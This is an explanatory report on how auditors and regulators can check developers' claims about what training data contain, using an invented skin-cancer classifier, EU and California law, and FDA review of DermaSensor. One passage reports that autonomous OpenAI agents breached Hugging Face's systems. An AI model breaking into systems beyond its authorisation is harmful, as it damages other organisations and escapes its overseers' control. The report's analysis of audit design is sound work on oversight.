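# Independent verification of developer claims about training data coverage

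## What does a claim about training data coverage say, and what would it take to check it?

Developers build most artificial intelligence (AI) systems from large collections of examples, and they often make public statements about which languages, groups of people, or weather and road conditions those collections contain, and in what amounts. Such a statement is a coverage claim. Hospitals, customers and regulators may rely on it when they decide whether a system suits the people it will serve, but they seldom see the data. Independent verification means that someone other than the developer, called an auditor, gathers enough evidence to accept or reject the claim. In the technical literature, the developer is usually the "prover" and the auditor the "verifier".

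Training data are the examples from which a model learns, such as photographs labeled with diagnoses. The model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program repeatedly runs examples through the function, measures the errors and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce those errors. Along the way, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, partly so that they do not have to start over after a crash. The finished model is one such set of weights. It contains no readable list of the training examples, so someone who has only the weights cannot look up how many of the photographs showed dark skin.

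A hypothetical company sells a classifier that estimates from a photograph whether a skin lesion is cancerous. The company says it trained the classifier on 500,000 images, of which 100,000 (20%) show dark skin. The true number is 60,000 (12%). Real buyers face a similar problem even with public data. In *Skin Type Diversity in Skin Lesion Datasets*, Alipour, Burke and Courtney (2024) reviewed 54 public skin-lesion datasets and found that only three recorded skin type, one of which had a single image of the darkest type.

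### Representativeness and coverage

A dataset is representative when its makeup matches that of a stated target population. It has coverage when it holds enough records of every relevant group, whatever the shares. Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018), in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, gave the second idea a formal definition. Each record in a dataset D has values for several attributes, such as skin tone and body site. A pattern P fixes the values of some attributes and leaves the others open, and a record matches P if it agrees on every fixed value. The coverage of P, written cov(P, D), is the number of records in D that match it. The pattern is covered if

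cov(P, D) ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold that somebody has to choose. Asudeh and his co-authors cite a statistical rule of thumb of about 30 records, and an older recommendation of 20 to 50 for each minor subgroup. *Chameleon* (2024), a later paper on filling such gaps with generated images, uses 50 as its example.

*Predictive Representativity* (Morales-Forero, Rueda et al., 2025) points out that lesions in darker-skinned people frequently appear on the palms or soles. Suppose that 20% of a clinic's patients have dark skin and that 6% of all lesions are on the palms or soles. Here are three possible datasets of 1,000 images, with one patient per image and a threshold of 30.

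| Group | Share of patients | Dataset A | Dataset B | Dataset C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light skin, palm or sole | 4% | 40 | 250 | 60 |
| Light skin, elsewhere | 76% | 760 | 250 | 740 |
| Dark skin, palm or sole | 2% | 20 | 250 | 0 |
| Dark skin, elsewhere | 18% | 180 | 250 | 200 |

Dataset A mirrors the clinic exactly, but its 20 images of dark-skinned palms and soles are too few to count as covering that group. Dataset B covers every group but is far from the clinic's distribution, since half of its images show dark skin. Dataset C matches the clinic on skin tone (20% dark) and on body site (6% palms or soles) but contains no dark-skinned palms or soles, so an auditor who checks one attribute at a time would pass it. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), a paper on aviation software, checks data this way, comparing it with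 the prescribed distribution parameter by parameter.

A larger dataset solves part of this problem. In a dataset of 500,000 images, a group with a 2% share has 10,000 images. In the invented case, dark skin as a whole is amply covered at either 12% or 20%, so the company's figure is wrong about the share of images, but a coverage test on skin tone alone would not catch the error. Gaps appear when more attributes are combined. Six skin types, ten body sites, eight diagnoses, six age bands and two sexes make 5,760 full combinations. An even spread would put about 87 images in each, but images are never spread evenly.

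Listing the gaps can also be slow. Asudeh and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee to list them in a time that grows only moderately (polynomially) with the size of the problem, because there can be too many gaps. Their programs report only the broadest ones, which are uncovered patterns whose immediate generalisations are all covered. In dataset A, "dark skin, palm or sole" is one of these, because the 200 images of dark skin and the 60 of palms or soles each meet the threshold. A human expert must still remove combinations that hardly occur, such as teenagers with graduate degrees. A coverage figure therefore depends on someone's choice of attributes, threshold and exclusions, and a developer can improve it by changing any of them.

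With a fixed number of records, there is usually a trade-off between matching a population's proportions and including more varied people. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, drew samples of 31,306 people from Californian census data. One method kept the proportions of age, sex and race, and another favoured people unlike most others in the data. The second method raised Shannon entropy, a standard diversity index, for race from 1.184 to 1.820, but it also raised the measured distance between the sample's racial makeup and California's from 0.000 to 1.318. The first sample gave better predictions inside California, while the second did so in most other states.

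### What the claim has to name

A claim that training data are "representative" is hard to audit because the word has several meanings. Around 1980 the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller sorted its uses into six: a bare assertion of quality, the absence of selective forces, a miniature of the population, a typical or ideal case, coverage, and a placeholder for a sampling method to be specified later. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard looked for these uses in 108 papers that introduced datasets at a leading machine-learning conference in 2021. About 61% used the coverage sense, 14% used the miniature sense, and 9% simply asserted representativeness; some did more than one. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, conclude that the word "can rarely stand alone". No sample can match a population on every variable at once, so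 it is misleading to call data representative without saying in what way and how far.

Claims that a dataset is "diverse" are no easier to check. In *Position: Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It*, Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024) reviewed 135 image and text datasets that their makers presented as more diverse, and found an explicit justification of the need for diverse data for only 52.9% of them. Of 21 datasets collected in real-world settings, 13 lacked information about who collected the data, where and when.

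Before an auditor can test the company's 20%, the company has to specify four things, starting with the population. HAM10000, a widely used set of about 10,000 skin-lesion images from Austria and Australia, has roughly one image of darker skin for every 20 of lighter skin. Morales-Forero and colleagues note that this may well reflect the source population, for which the literature reports a ratio of 22 to 1. The same images would very poorly represent the patients of a clinic in Bogotá, where the team collected its own test images and found that models trained on HAM10000 did worse on darker skin.

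The reported share also depends on how the attribute is defined. Dermatologists commonly use the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest). A company that counts types IV to VI as dark will report a larger share from the same photographs than one that counts only V and VI. The share can also change with who rates the photographs. In *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales* (Cu, Dundas and colleagues, 2025), three annotators rated facial images of 90 hospital patients. Agreement between pairs of annotators on the Fitzpatrick scale ranged from 0.29 to 0.63, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Patients tended to place themselves near the ends of the scale, while annotators placed them nearer the middle.

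Whether a developer counts images, lesions or patients can change a coverage figure as much as misreporting would. The public ISIC 2020 set has 33,126 images from 2,056 patients, or about 16 per patient, according to *Federated and Transfer Learning Methods for the Classification of Melanoma*. *A dataset of skin lesion images collected in Argentina* describes records with separate identifiers for the file, the lesion and the patient, so the dataset's users can count any of the three. If the company had 20 photographs of each dark-skinned patient and 10 of each light-skinned one, dark-skinned patients could account for 20% of the images but only 11% of the patients.

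Finally, a coverage figure depends on where in the data pipeline it is measured. Between collection and training, developers remove duplicates, discard poor images and hold some back for testing. Zhao and colleagues warn that quality filters based on consensus tend to exclude unusual examples, so a share measured before filtering may no longer be accurate afterwards. Developers may also repeat scarce examples. If the company used each of its 60,000 dark-skin images twice as often as the others in training, they would make up 21% of the images the model processed but only 12% of the distinct images.

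An auditor could test a claim like this: at least 20% of the 500,000 distinct images in the final training set, counted after filtering and before any repetition, show skin of Fitzpatrick types IV to VI, as rated by a panel of three dermatologists, and the intended users are adult patients of dermatology clinics in a named country.

### Three questions that come apart

An auditor has to answer three separate questions to check even a precise claim. The dataset question is whether the dataset shown to the auditor has the claimed makeup. The model question is whether the developer trained the model on all of that dataset and on nothing else important. The population question is whether the claimed makeup suits the people or conditions the system will encounter.

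A company could show an auditor 500,000 images, exactly 20% of which show dark skin, and sell a model trained on an older set with 12%. The dataset would match the company's claim, but the model would not have been trained on it. Or the company could train the model on exactly the files it disclosed, but the labels could put the share of dark skin at 20% when it is actually 12%. Even if the labels were correct and the model was trained on the disclosed files, a 20% share might still be unsuitable for a clinic where half the patients have dark skin.

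The population question has its own difficulty. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. A company that sells to clinics all over the world, for example, has no table of its future patients' skin types. Even good answers to all three questions would not show that the classifier works. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, stress that one dataset can yield many models, which may differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness depending on the rest of the training process.

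### Why auditors rarely get the files

Developers resist the obvious remedy, which is to give the auditor all the data, and some of their reasons are good. A curated medical dataset is expensive to build, and a competitor would gain from a copy. Photographs of patients are private, and the patients may have consented to research only at one hospital. Third parties often own the copyright in images or text, so a developer may need their permission before passing on copies, and they may sue once they learn that their work is in the set. Size is also an obstacle. At ten seconds an image, one person would need about 35 working weeks to look through 500,000 photographs, and no one could read all the text used to train a large language model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that deeper access exposes valuable or security-critical assets to leaks, theft and sabotage, and calls for secure channels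 and legal safeguards.

What auditors get instead varies. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish these kinds of access:

- Black-box access: the auditor sends inputs to the model and sees the outputs.
- Grey-box access: the auditor also sees some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer.
- White-box access: the auditor has the weights and can examine or retrain the model. In a restricted form, the auditor can run any analysis on the weights but cannot copy them.
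- Outside-the-box access: the auditor sees material about how the developer built the system, including documentation, source code and training data.

Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the necessary minimum because its results concern the system people will use. Casper and colleagues think it is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Their position is stronger for coverage claims, because these are about the data and a model's outputs provide only indirect evidence of it. More computing power or more test queries can sometimes make up for missing access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained simulated auditors on thousands of small classifiers and four language models. Queries and computing power mattered more than access to the model's internals for estimating how differently a classifier treated two groups. Internal access was decisive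 for detecting a developer who had swapped the model's real answers for others, so an auditor who suspects deceit has more reason to insist on internal access.

Actual checks can fall well short of this. After autonomous OpenAI agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only external investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

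### Honest mistakes, false claims and commitments

The company's 20% could be an honest mistake. Suppose it labeled skin tone with software that marked one in ten of the 440,000 light-skin images as dark (44,000) and missed 4,000 of the 60,000 dark-skin images. Adding the 56,000 it labeled correctly gives 100,000 dark-skin images, the figure in the claim. Labeling software can err more in one direction than the other. The AI classifier in *Skin color representation in orthopedic literature* rated skin on average 0.39 types darker than a dermatologist did, and the two agreed exactly on only 45.7% of figures.

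An honest company supplies its real files, so an auditor can find a mistake of this sort by relabelling some of the images. A company that means to deceive can choose which images to show, add borrowed images of dark skin for the audit, or train on a different dataset. Methods that assume good faith fail against such a company. The first defence is to make the company commit to a fixed dataset before it knows what the auditor will ask.

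Hash functions make this possible. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, while changing one pixel of an image gives a completely different one. A developer can therefore publish the hash of a dataset or checkpoint to commit to its contents while keeping them secret. If the developer later produces different contents, the hash will not match, assuming that nobody can find two different files with the same hash. Short or predictable records can be guessed, since anyone could hash the words "light" and "dark" and compare the results with the published hash of a label. To prevent this, the developer adds a long random number to each record before hashing and reveals that number only when it discloses the record.

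With a single hash for the whole dataset, the auditor would need all 500,000 images to check any one of them. A Merkle tree removes that need. For four images with hashes h1, h2, h3 and h4, the company hashes h1 and h2 together to get h12, hashes h3 and h4 together to get h34, then hashes h12 and h34 together to get the root. It publishes only the root. To prove that image 3 belongs to the set, the company hands over image 3 along with h4 and h12. The auditor computes h3 from the image, then h34, then the root, and checks it against the published one. For 500,000 images the tree has 19 levels, so each opened image comes with 19 hashes, 608 bytes in all.

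The company must publish the root before the auditor chooses, at random, which images to open. A commitment does not show whether its contents are true. A root built over 48,000 wrong labels is as binding as one built over correct labels, and the hash of a checkpoint fixes the weights without showing which data produced them.

### Two ways for an audit to go wrong

An auditor with less than the full dataset can accept a false claim (false acceptance) or reject a true one (false rejection). Suppose the auditor opens 100 random images, labels them correctly, and accepts the 20% claim if at least 16 show dark skin. The auditor will wrongly accept the claim about 14% of the time if the true share is 12%, and wrongly reject it about 13% of the time if the true share is 20%. For a given amount of evidence, a stricter threshold reduces false acceptance but increases false rejection. If the auditor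 requires at least 18 dark-skin images instead, false acceptance falls to about 5% and false rejection rises to about 27%.

How much evidence an audit should require depends on who should bear the burden of proof. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption. If the auditor must presume compliance and prove otherwise, the developer benefits from releasing as little as possible. If the auditor presumes noncompliance, weak evidence counts against the developer, who then has a reason to open more of the data.

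## What do AI laws and audits let outsiders check today?

An auditor can make a developer prove its claims only if a law or contract gives the auditor leverage over the developer. AI laws regulate training data in three ways. A data duty requires the developer to use suitable data, a publication duty requires it to publish a description of the data, and an inspection power lets a named authority demand documents, the model or the data files. A publication duty on its own would not expose a false 20% figure, because nobody has to check the published description against the images.

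In the European Union, the invented skin-lesion company's classifier will count as a high-risk system, so the company will have a legal duty regarding its data and authorities will have inspection powers. Neither the EU's nor California's publication rules require the company to publish anything about its 500,000 images, because the EU's cover only general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and California's cover only generative AI.

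### The EU's duty to use suitable data

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the data used to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, in view of the intended purpose. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists CV-sorting software, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery as examples of high-risk uses. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system is meant to be used, and reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting. The developer must examine the data for bias and identify relevant gaps.

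Article 10 therefore addresses the population question, but it sets no minimum share or count. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) say the requirement is difficult partly because of phrases such as "sufficiently" and "to the best extent possible". Technical standards should eventually make the wording more concrete, but they are late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) gives that delay as one reason for amending the Act.

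This amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the high-risk duties, which would otherwise have begun in August 2026. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The later date applies to the skin-lesion classifier because it is a medical device. The Commission may also limit particular AI Act requirements for a type of product if that product's safety law gives equivalent protection.

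Developers of high-risk systems will have to keep a technical file that describes the training datasets, including their origin, scope and main characteristics, and how the data were selected and labelled. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that developers must keep this file available to national authorities for ten years, but the list of things to keep does not include the datasets. An authority that opens an inquiry in year eight may therefore find a description of 500,000 images but not the images themselves. Customers are entitled to less, because the instructions for use must cover the training data only "when appropriate".

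EU privacy law restricts the use of data on ethnicity and health, which complicates any check on coverage by either. The original Act let developers of high-risk systems process such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to other developers and to organisations that use AI systems, with the same safeguards. Under these safeguards, other parties may not access the data, and the developer must delete them once it has corrected the bias. If the company recorded its patients' ethnic origin under this permission, it could give a private auditor the totals but not the records behind them.

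### Who may open the datasets

For some high-risk systems, the Act requires an assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to check products before sale. Annex VII gives this body full access to the training, validation and testing datasets, remotely if necessary, where relevant and as far as its task requires. If the training data fall short of the Act's requirements, the developer must retrain the system before applying again. The body can access the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after other reasonable means of checking have failed. In most AI audits, by contrast, outsiders test the model and never see the data.

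Few stand-alone systems will go through this procedure. Makers of hiring, education and credit-scoring systems assess themselves, and makers of biometric systems may also do so if they fully apply the official standards. AI in regulated products follows the product's existing assessment route, so the notified body that examines the skin-lesion classifier as a medical device would also have the right to the data under Annex VII.

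Market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that police products on sale, have a similar right under Article 74. They may demand full access to the datasets of any high-risk system where their task requires it, including systems that makers assessed themselves. They can demand source code only if tests based on the data and documents are insufficient. Staffing and organisation may limit them more than the law does. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, cites a European Parliament briefing that says only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their contact point for market surveillance by March 2026. The deadline was August 2025.

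The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has different powers. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate models (Article 92) and request corrective measures (Article 93). The documents include a technical file that must give the number of data points, their scope and main characteristics, and the methods for finding unsuitable or biased data. Article 92 provides for access to the model, including its source code, but does not mention the training data. The Office might try to obtain a sample of the data under Article 91, which also covers any further information it needs to assess compliance, though the wording is much less direct than Article 74's.

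The AI Office has a clearer route when a developer builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, because it can then act as the market surveillance authority for that system, with the same right to the datasets. This could matter for a large developer that sells its own hiring tool.

| Who looks | Systems covered | What they may see of the training data | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
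| The public | General-purpose models | A summary on an official template | August 2025 |
| Customers | High-risk systems | Information in the instructions, "when appropriate" | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Notified bodies | Some high-risk systems | The full datasets, where necessary | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Market surveillance authorities | High-risk systems | The full datasets, where necessary | December 2027 or August 2028 |
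| AI Office | General-purpose models | Technical file and answers to questions | August 2026 |

The Act gives authorities a right to the full datasets but does not specify how many records they should open or who should label them. A Chinese standard for generative AI, by contrast, prescribes random samples. An authority that accepted the skin-lesion company's own labels would count 100,000 dark-skin images and confirm the false 20% figure.

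### The public summary for general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025, although they have until August 2027 for models that were already on the market. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) specifies what the summary must contain. The first part identifies the developer and model, and gives the types of data, such as text or images, and their sizes and general characteristics. The second lists the main datasets and describes content from websites, users and other AI models. The third covers data processing, especially measures to respect copyright and remove illegal content. The summary must cover all stages of training, from the first pass over bulk text to the final adjustments.

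How much a developer must disclose depends on where the data came from. For scraped content, a developer must name the top 10% of domains by volume of content (for small firms, the top 5% or 1,000 domains). Licensed data need little description, and a developer may describe a private dataset in general terms unless its use is publicly known. The developer gives the size of each type of data only as one of three very broad ranges. The Commission does not require "the exact mix and composition of data sources" because, it says, this would expose trade secrets.

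The notice suggests that the summary may help companies that build on a model assess the diversity of its data. The summary allows only a rough assessment, however. If a developer claimed that 5% of its training text was in Swahili, a reader could look for Swahili websites among the listed domains but could not calculate the share, because the summary gives neither the total nor the amount from each source. Open Future, a European think tank, had proposed exact figures for size and composition, and its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes the AI Office for settling for approximate ranges.

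The AI Office may check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it will not go through the data work by work or check whether particular content was used. Developers should report "in good faith". A developer that fills in the template incorrectly can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Many developers at first published nothing in the required form. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) graded five summaries, mainly from open-source projects, in March 2026. Four passed, including the one for Apertus, a Swiss model, which got top marks throughout, while Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. They found no summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI, and suspected that these companies were taking advantage of the year in which the duty applied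 but the Commission could not yet enforce it.

### The AI Office's first requests

That year ended on 2 August 2026. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models that the Act treats as posing systemic risks got additional questions.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, describes two sets of questions. The Commission required some developers of the most advanced models to explain how they protect their models from theft, monitor their use after release, and act on outside safety recommendations. It also asked how much access they give to external evaluators. Separately, the Office asked more than 30 companies how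 they comply with EU copyright law. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal copyright questions.

The questions about data concerned copyright and missing summaries. Virkkunen's account includes nothing about the share of any language or group. The Office could still ask a developer about this, and the Act allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies, a risk that a false marketing claim may not carry. To discover that a reply was false, however, the Office would need evidence from another source, such as whistleblowers, for whom it has opened a channel.

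### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. The summary must cover twelve topics, which include the sources and types of data, the approximate number of data points, the presence of copyrighted or personal material, cleaning methods and the use of synthetic data. None of the topics requires developers to report what share of the data any language or group makes up.

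The bill was originally meant to let Californians make informed choices among AI products, but it became vaguer as it moved through the legislature. Shen and colleagues describe how, after industry objected, lawmakers replaced "a description" of the data with a high-level summary, accepted general ranges for the number of data points, and narrowed the law to generative AI.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have posted statements. OpenAI's is a short list of sources: publicly available data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, acknowledging that its datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic attempted to address every topic, and its statement is the most detailed. Shen and colleagues judge that none is specific enough to protect copyright or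 personal data. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, adds that readers cannot use the statements to compare how different datasets might affect particular populations.

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law. It argued that the Fifth Amendment protects its trade secrets from forced disclosure, and that the First protects it from having to make statements against its will. A federal court in California denied the challenge in March 2026, and xAI has appealed. The company's complaint also questioned what consumers would gain from the disclosures, which Shen and colleagues regard as a fair hit at the law's design.

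AB 2013 assigns no agency to check the statements. The state's attorney general could sue under California's general unfair competition law, which caps civil penalties at $2,500 per violation. Private parties can sue only if the failure to disclose has cost them money, and they can win a court order or restitution but no penalty. An honest statement might help a copyright owner bring a much larger claim. Shen and colleagues conclude that a developer might rationally prefer to break the disclosure law.

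### Is disclosure worth having?

Shen and colleagues place these weaknesses in a wider argument about three fallacies of data transparency policy. The first is to assume that the required disclosures can serve the policy's stated goal. They argue that an auditor needs either the full data or a sufficiently large random sample to judge how well training data represent a population, and that existing policy often requires neither. This is true of what developers must publish, but it overstates the limits of the EU's inspection powers. From December 2027, those powers will entitle some authorities to full datasets, but only for high-risk systems.

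The second fallacy is to assume that a disclosure will be accurate because the law requires it. Advocates of AI transparency often cite American nutrition labels as a model, so Shen and colleagues looked at how officials police those labels. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found from random samples that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped verifying labels by random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. A laboratory can measure the vitamins in food bought from a shop, but an AI regulator has no equivalent sample to test, because the training data stay with the developer even when the public can use the model.

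The third fallacy is to assume that disclosure will have its intended effect. Readers may not understand the information, may have no better product to switch to, or may get useless detail from companies that comply only formally. After US law began to require sesame on allergen labels, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies risked less by listing it than by leaving it out. A developer could similarly hide a poor dataset in a list of thousands of sources. Even an accurate, widely read disclosure would not be enough to predict the model's behaviour, because developers can give scarce examples extra weight during training.

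Orr has a different objection, that knowing what a dataset contains tells outsiders little about why the developer included it or how anyone could contest the choice. Documentation written afterwards tends to turn improvised decisions into a tidy story. His example is web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training. Developers do not reveal how their crawlers select pages, and research on crawling shows that such rules can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites. Martino Lena makes a related point about safety claims, and proposes a public taxonomy that would make developers' choices visible without dictating them. The skin-lesion company's decision to count Fitzpatrick type IV as dark skin is one such choice.

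Orr is right that reasons matter for the population question. If the company explained that it used images from two hospitals because they had digital archives, a buyer could judge whether those hospitals' patients resemble its own. But an explanation cannot show whether 12% or 20% of the images are of dark skin. An auditor needs facts about the dataset's contents to check that. Orr finds such facts insufficient, but current mandates do not supply them either.

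Blankvoort and colleagues offer the best defence of disclosure. They accept that the EU template has serious shortcomings, but argue that without it copyright holders, privacy watchdogs and researchers would know even less about what goes into the leading models. Small open-source teams have also received passing grades, which weakens the argument that disclosure is too burdensome. Even if nobody verifies a published statement at the time, it puts the developer's claims about coverage on record, so that a former employee, a data supplier or a regulator with access to the files can later contradict them. This works only if the statement is specific, such as "at least 20% of the images show Fitzpatrick types IV to VI", because a vague one like "a variety of data sources" can hardly be false.

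Shen and colleagues would keep disclosure, but they recommend a standard format, a single responsible agency with enough funding, penalties proportional to the violation, and support for journalists, academics and other intermediaries who can interpret the disclosures. The EU already has the standard format and the penalties.

### Who audits AI, and what they examine

Besides public authorities, AI auditors include certification companies, accounting and consulting firms, university researchers and nonprofit evaluators. Developers normally choose and pay the commercial auditors, just as manufacturers pay the notified bodies that assess their products. Some evaluators avoid such payments. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has said it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits.

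Pollution auditing offers good evidence that payment affects auditors' findings. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment in which they assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their measurements. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit. The skin-lesion company's auditor would face the same temptation to misreport if the company could switch auditors after a bad result.

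AI auditors have no generally accepted standard for checking a coverage claim. The best-known certifiable standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages AI, including its procedures for data quality and provenance. Anthropic obtained certification under it in January 2025. Certification means that the certifier found suitable procedures in place, but it does not measure the composition of any dataset. The ISO/IEC 5259 series is more relevant because it includes measures of representativeness, but someone still has to choose the target population and decide how closely the data must match it. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance for developers' safety and security practices, ranging from time-limited audits to continuous checks designed to withstand deception.

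Auditors have examined training data in detail mainly when the data were public. In 2023, David Thiel of Stanford University identified child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, an open collection of links to images that developers had used to train image generators. For proprietary systems, outsiders more often get access to the model, some documents and interviews than to the training data. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had less access and could not query the main model. In a lawsuit, however, a US court has allowed copyright owners to inspect a developer's training data.

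American laws that mention outside audits do not necessarily give auditors access to training data. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, then divides each rate by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The auditor needs records of the tool's results to do this, but does not have to see its training data. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, requires large developers to publish their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. It does not require an independent audit, so a developer could comply without letting outsiders count the languages or groups in its data.

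The newest federal initiative, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary. Companies signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. Because controls are procedures, an auditor could approve them without examining any training data, unless the standards also require a check of that data.

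## How do medical device regulators check whether training data fit the patients?

Medical device regulators can keep a product off the market until its maker answers their questions, which gives them more leverage than most AI auditors have. They ask makers to describe their training data, but they rely mainly on tests of the finished device on new patients. If the invented skin-lesion company applied to the FDA, it would have to describe its 500,000 images, but reviewers probably would not count how many show dark skin.

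### What the FDA asks makers to report

Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval.

The FDA's draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), sets out what the agency wants to know about data. The guidance will not bind device makers even when it is final. It was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finalising it a top priority for the next twelve months, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. A year earlier, the FDA had put it on its lower-priority list.

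Under the draft, the FDA wants much the same information about training data as about test data. The maker should name the hospitals that supplied the data and give the collection dates, the size of each dataset and the cleaning steps. It should say who labelled the data, what their qualifications were and how they settled disagreements. It should also explain how the data represent the intended patients, with distributions of age, sex, race, disease severity and equipment, and justify any that are missing. A maker that started from a pre-trained model should also identify the data used to train that model.

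A reviewer could discover the invented company's mistake by asking some of these questions. To describe its labelling honestly, the company would have to say that software rated the skin tones, and the reviewer could then ask how often the software was wrong. But the list of what the maker supplies covers descriptions, explanations and analyses, not the training images. In a 510(k) review, the FDA also does not generally assess whether the maker follows the quality-system rules, which govern how device companies design products and keep records.

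The agency is more demanding about test data. Makers should keep these data away from the developers and generally collect them at different sites from the training data; at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. They should report accuracy by sex, age, race, ethnicity, site and equipment, such as the brand of camera. However, only subgroups about which the maker makes a specific claim have to be large enough for a firm statistical conclusion. A company that makes no claim about dark skin can therefore test fewer dark-skinned patients than one that advertises good results for them.

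For some skin-cancer software, the FDA has gone beyond recommendations and set requirements. *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register in March, covers software that assists physicians trained in diagnosing skin cancer, which would probably include the invented classifier. Makers must test these devices across ages, body sites and skin types, and the labelling must describe the patients whose data were used to develop or train the algorithm. The FDA added these requirements after its outside advisers pointed out the risk of bias in 2022, although most of those advisers thought there was too little information to set adequate rules.

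### DermaSensor's review

DermaSensor is a handheld device that helps primary care physicians decide whether to refer a patient with a suspicious skin lesion to a dermatologist. It shines light on the lesion and analyses the light that scatters back. The FDA authorised it through the De Novo route in January 2024. The agency's decision summary, which the medical-software consultancy Innolitics reproduces online, gives the skin types of the patients in both the training set and the main test.

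| Fitzpatrick skin type | Training patients | Test patients |
|---|---|---|
| I to III | 643 (60.3%) | 729 (72.5%) |
| IV | 46 (4.3%) | 148 (14.7%) |
| V | 8 (0.7%) | 110 (10.9%) |
| VI | 3 (0.3%) | 18 (1.8%) |
| Unknown | 367 (34.4%) | 0 |

Of the 1,067 training patients, 57 (5%) were known to have skin of types IV to VI. The share would be 40% if all the patients of unknown skin type also belonged to that group. If the maker had claimed that the share was 20%, nobody could have used these figures to confirm or refute it. The maker also had no record of the body site for 83% of the training lesions. The FDA authorised the device despite these gaps because the case for the device's safety and effectiveness rested on clinical tests.

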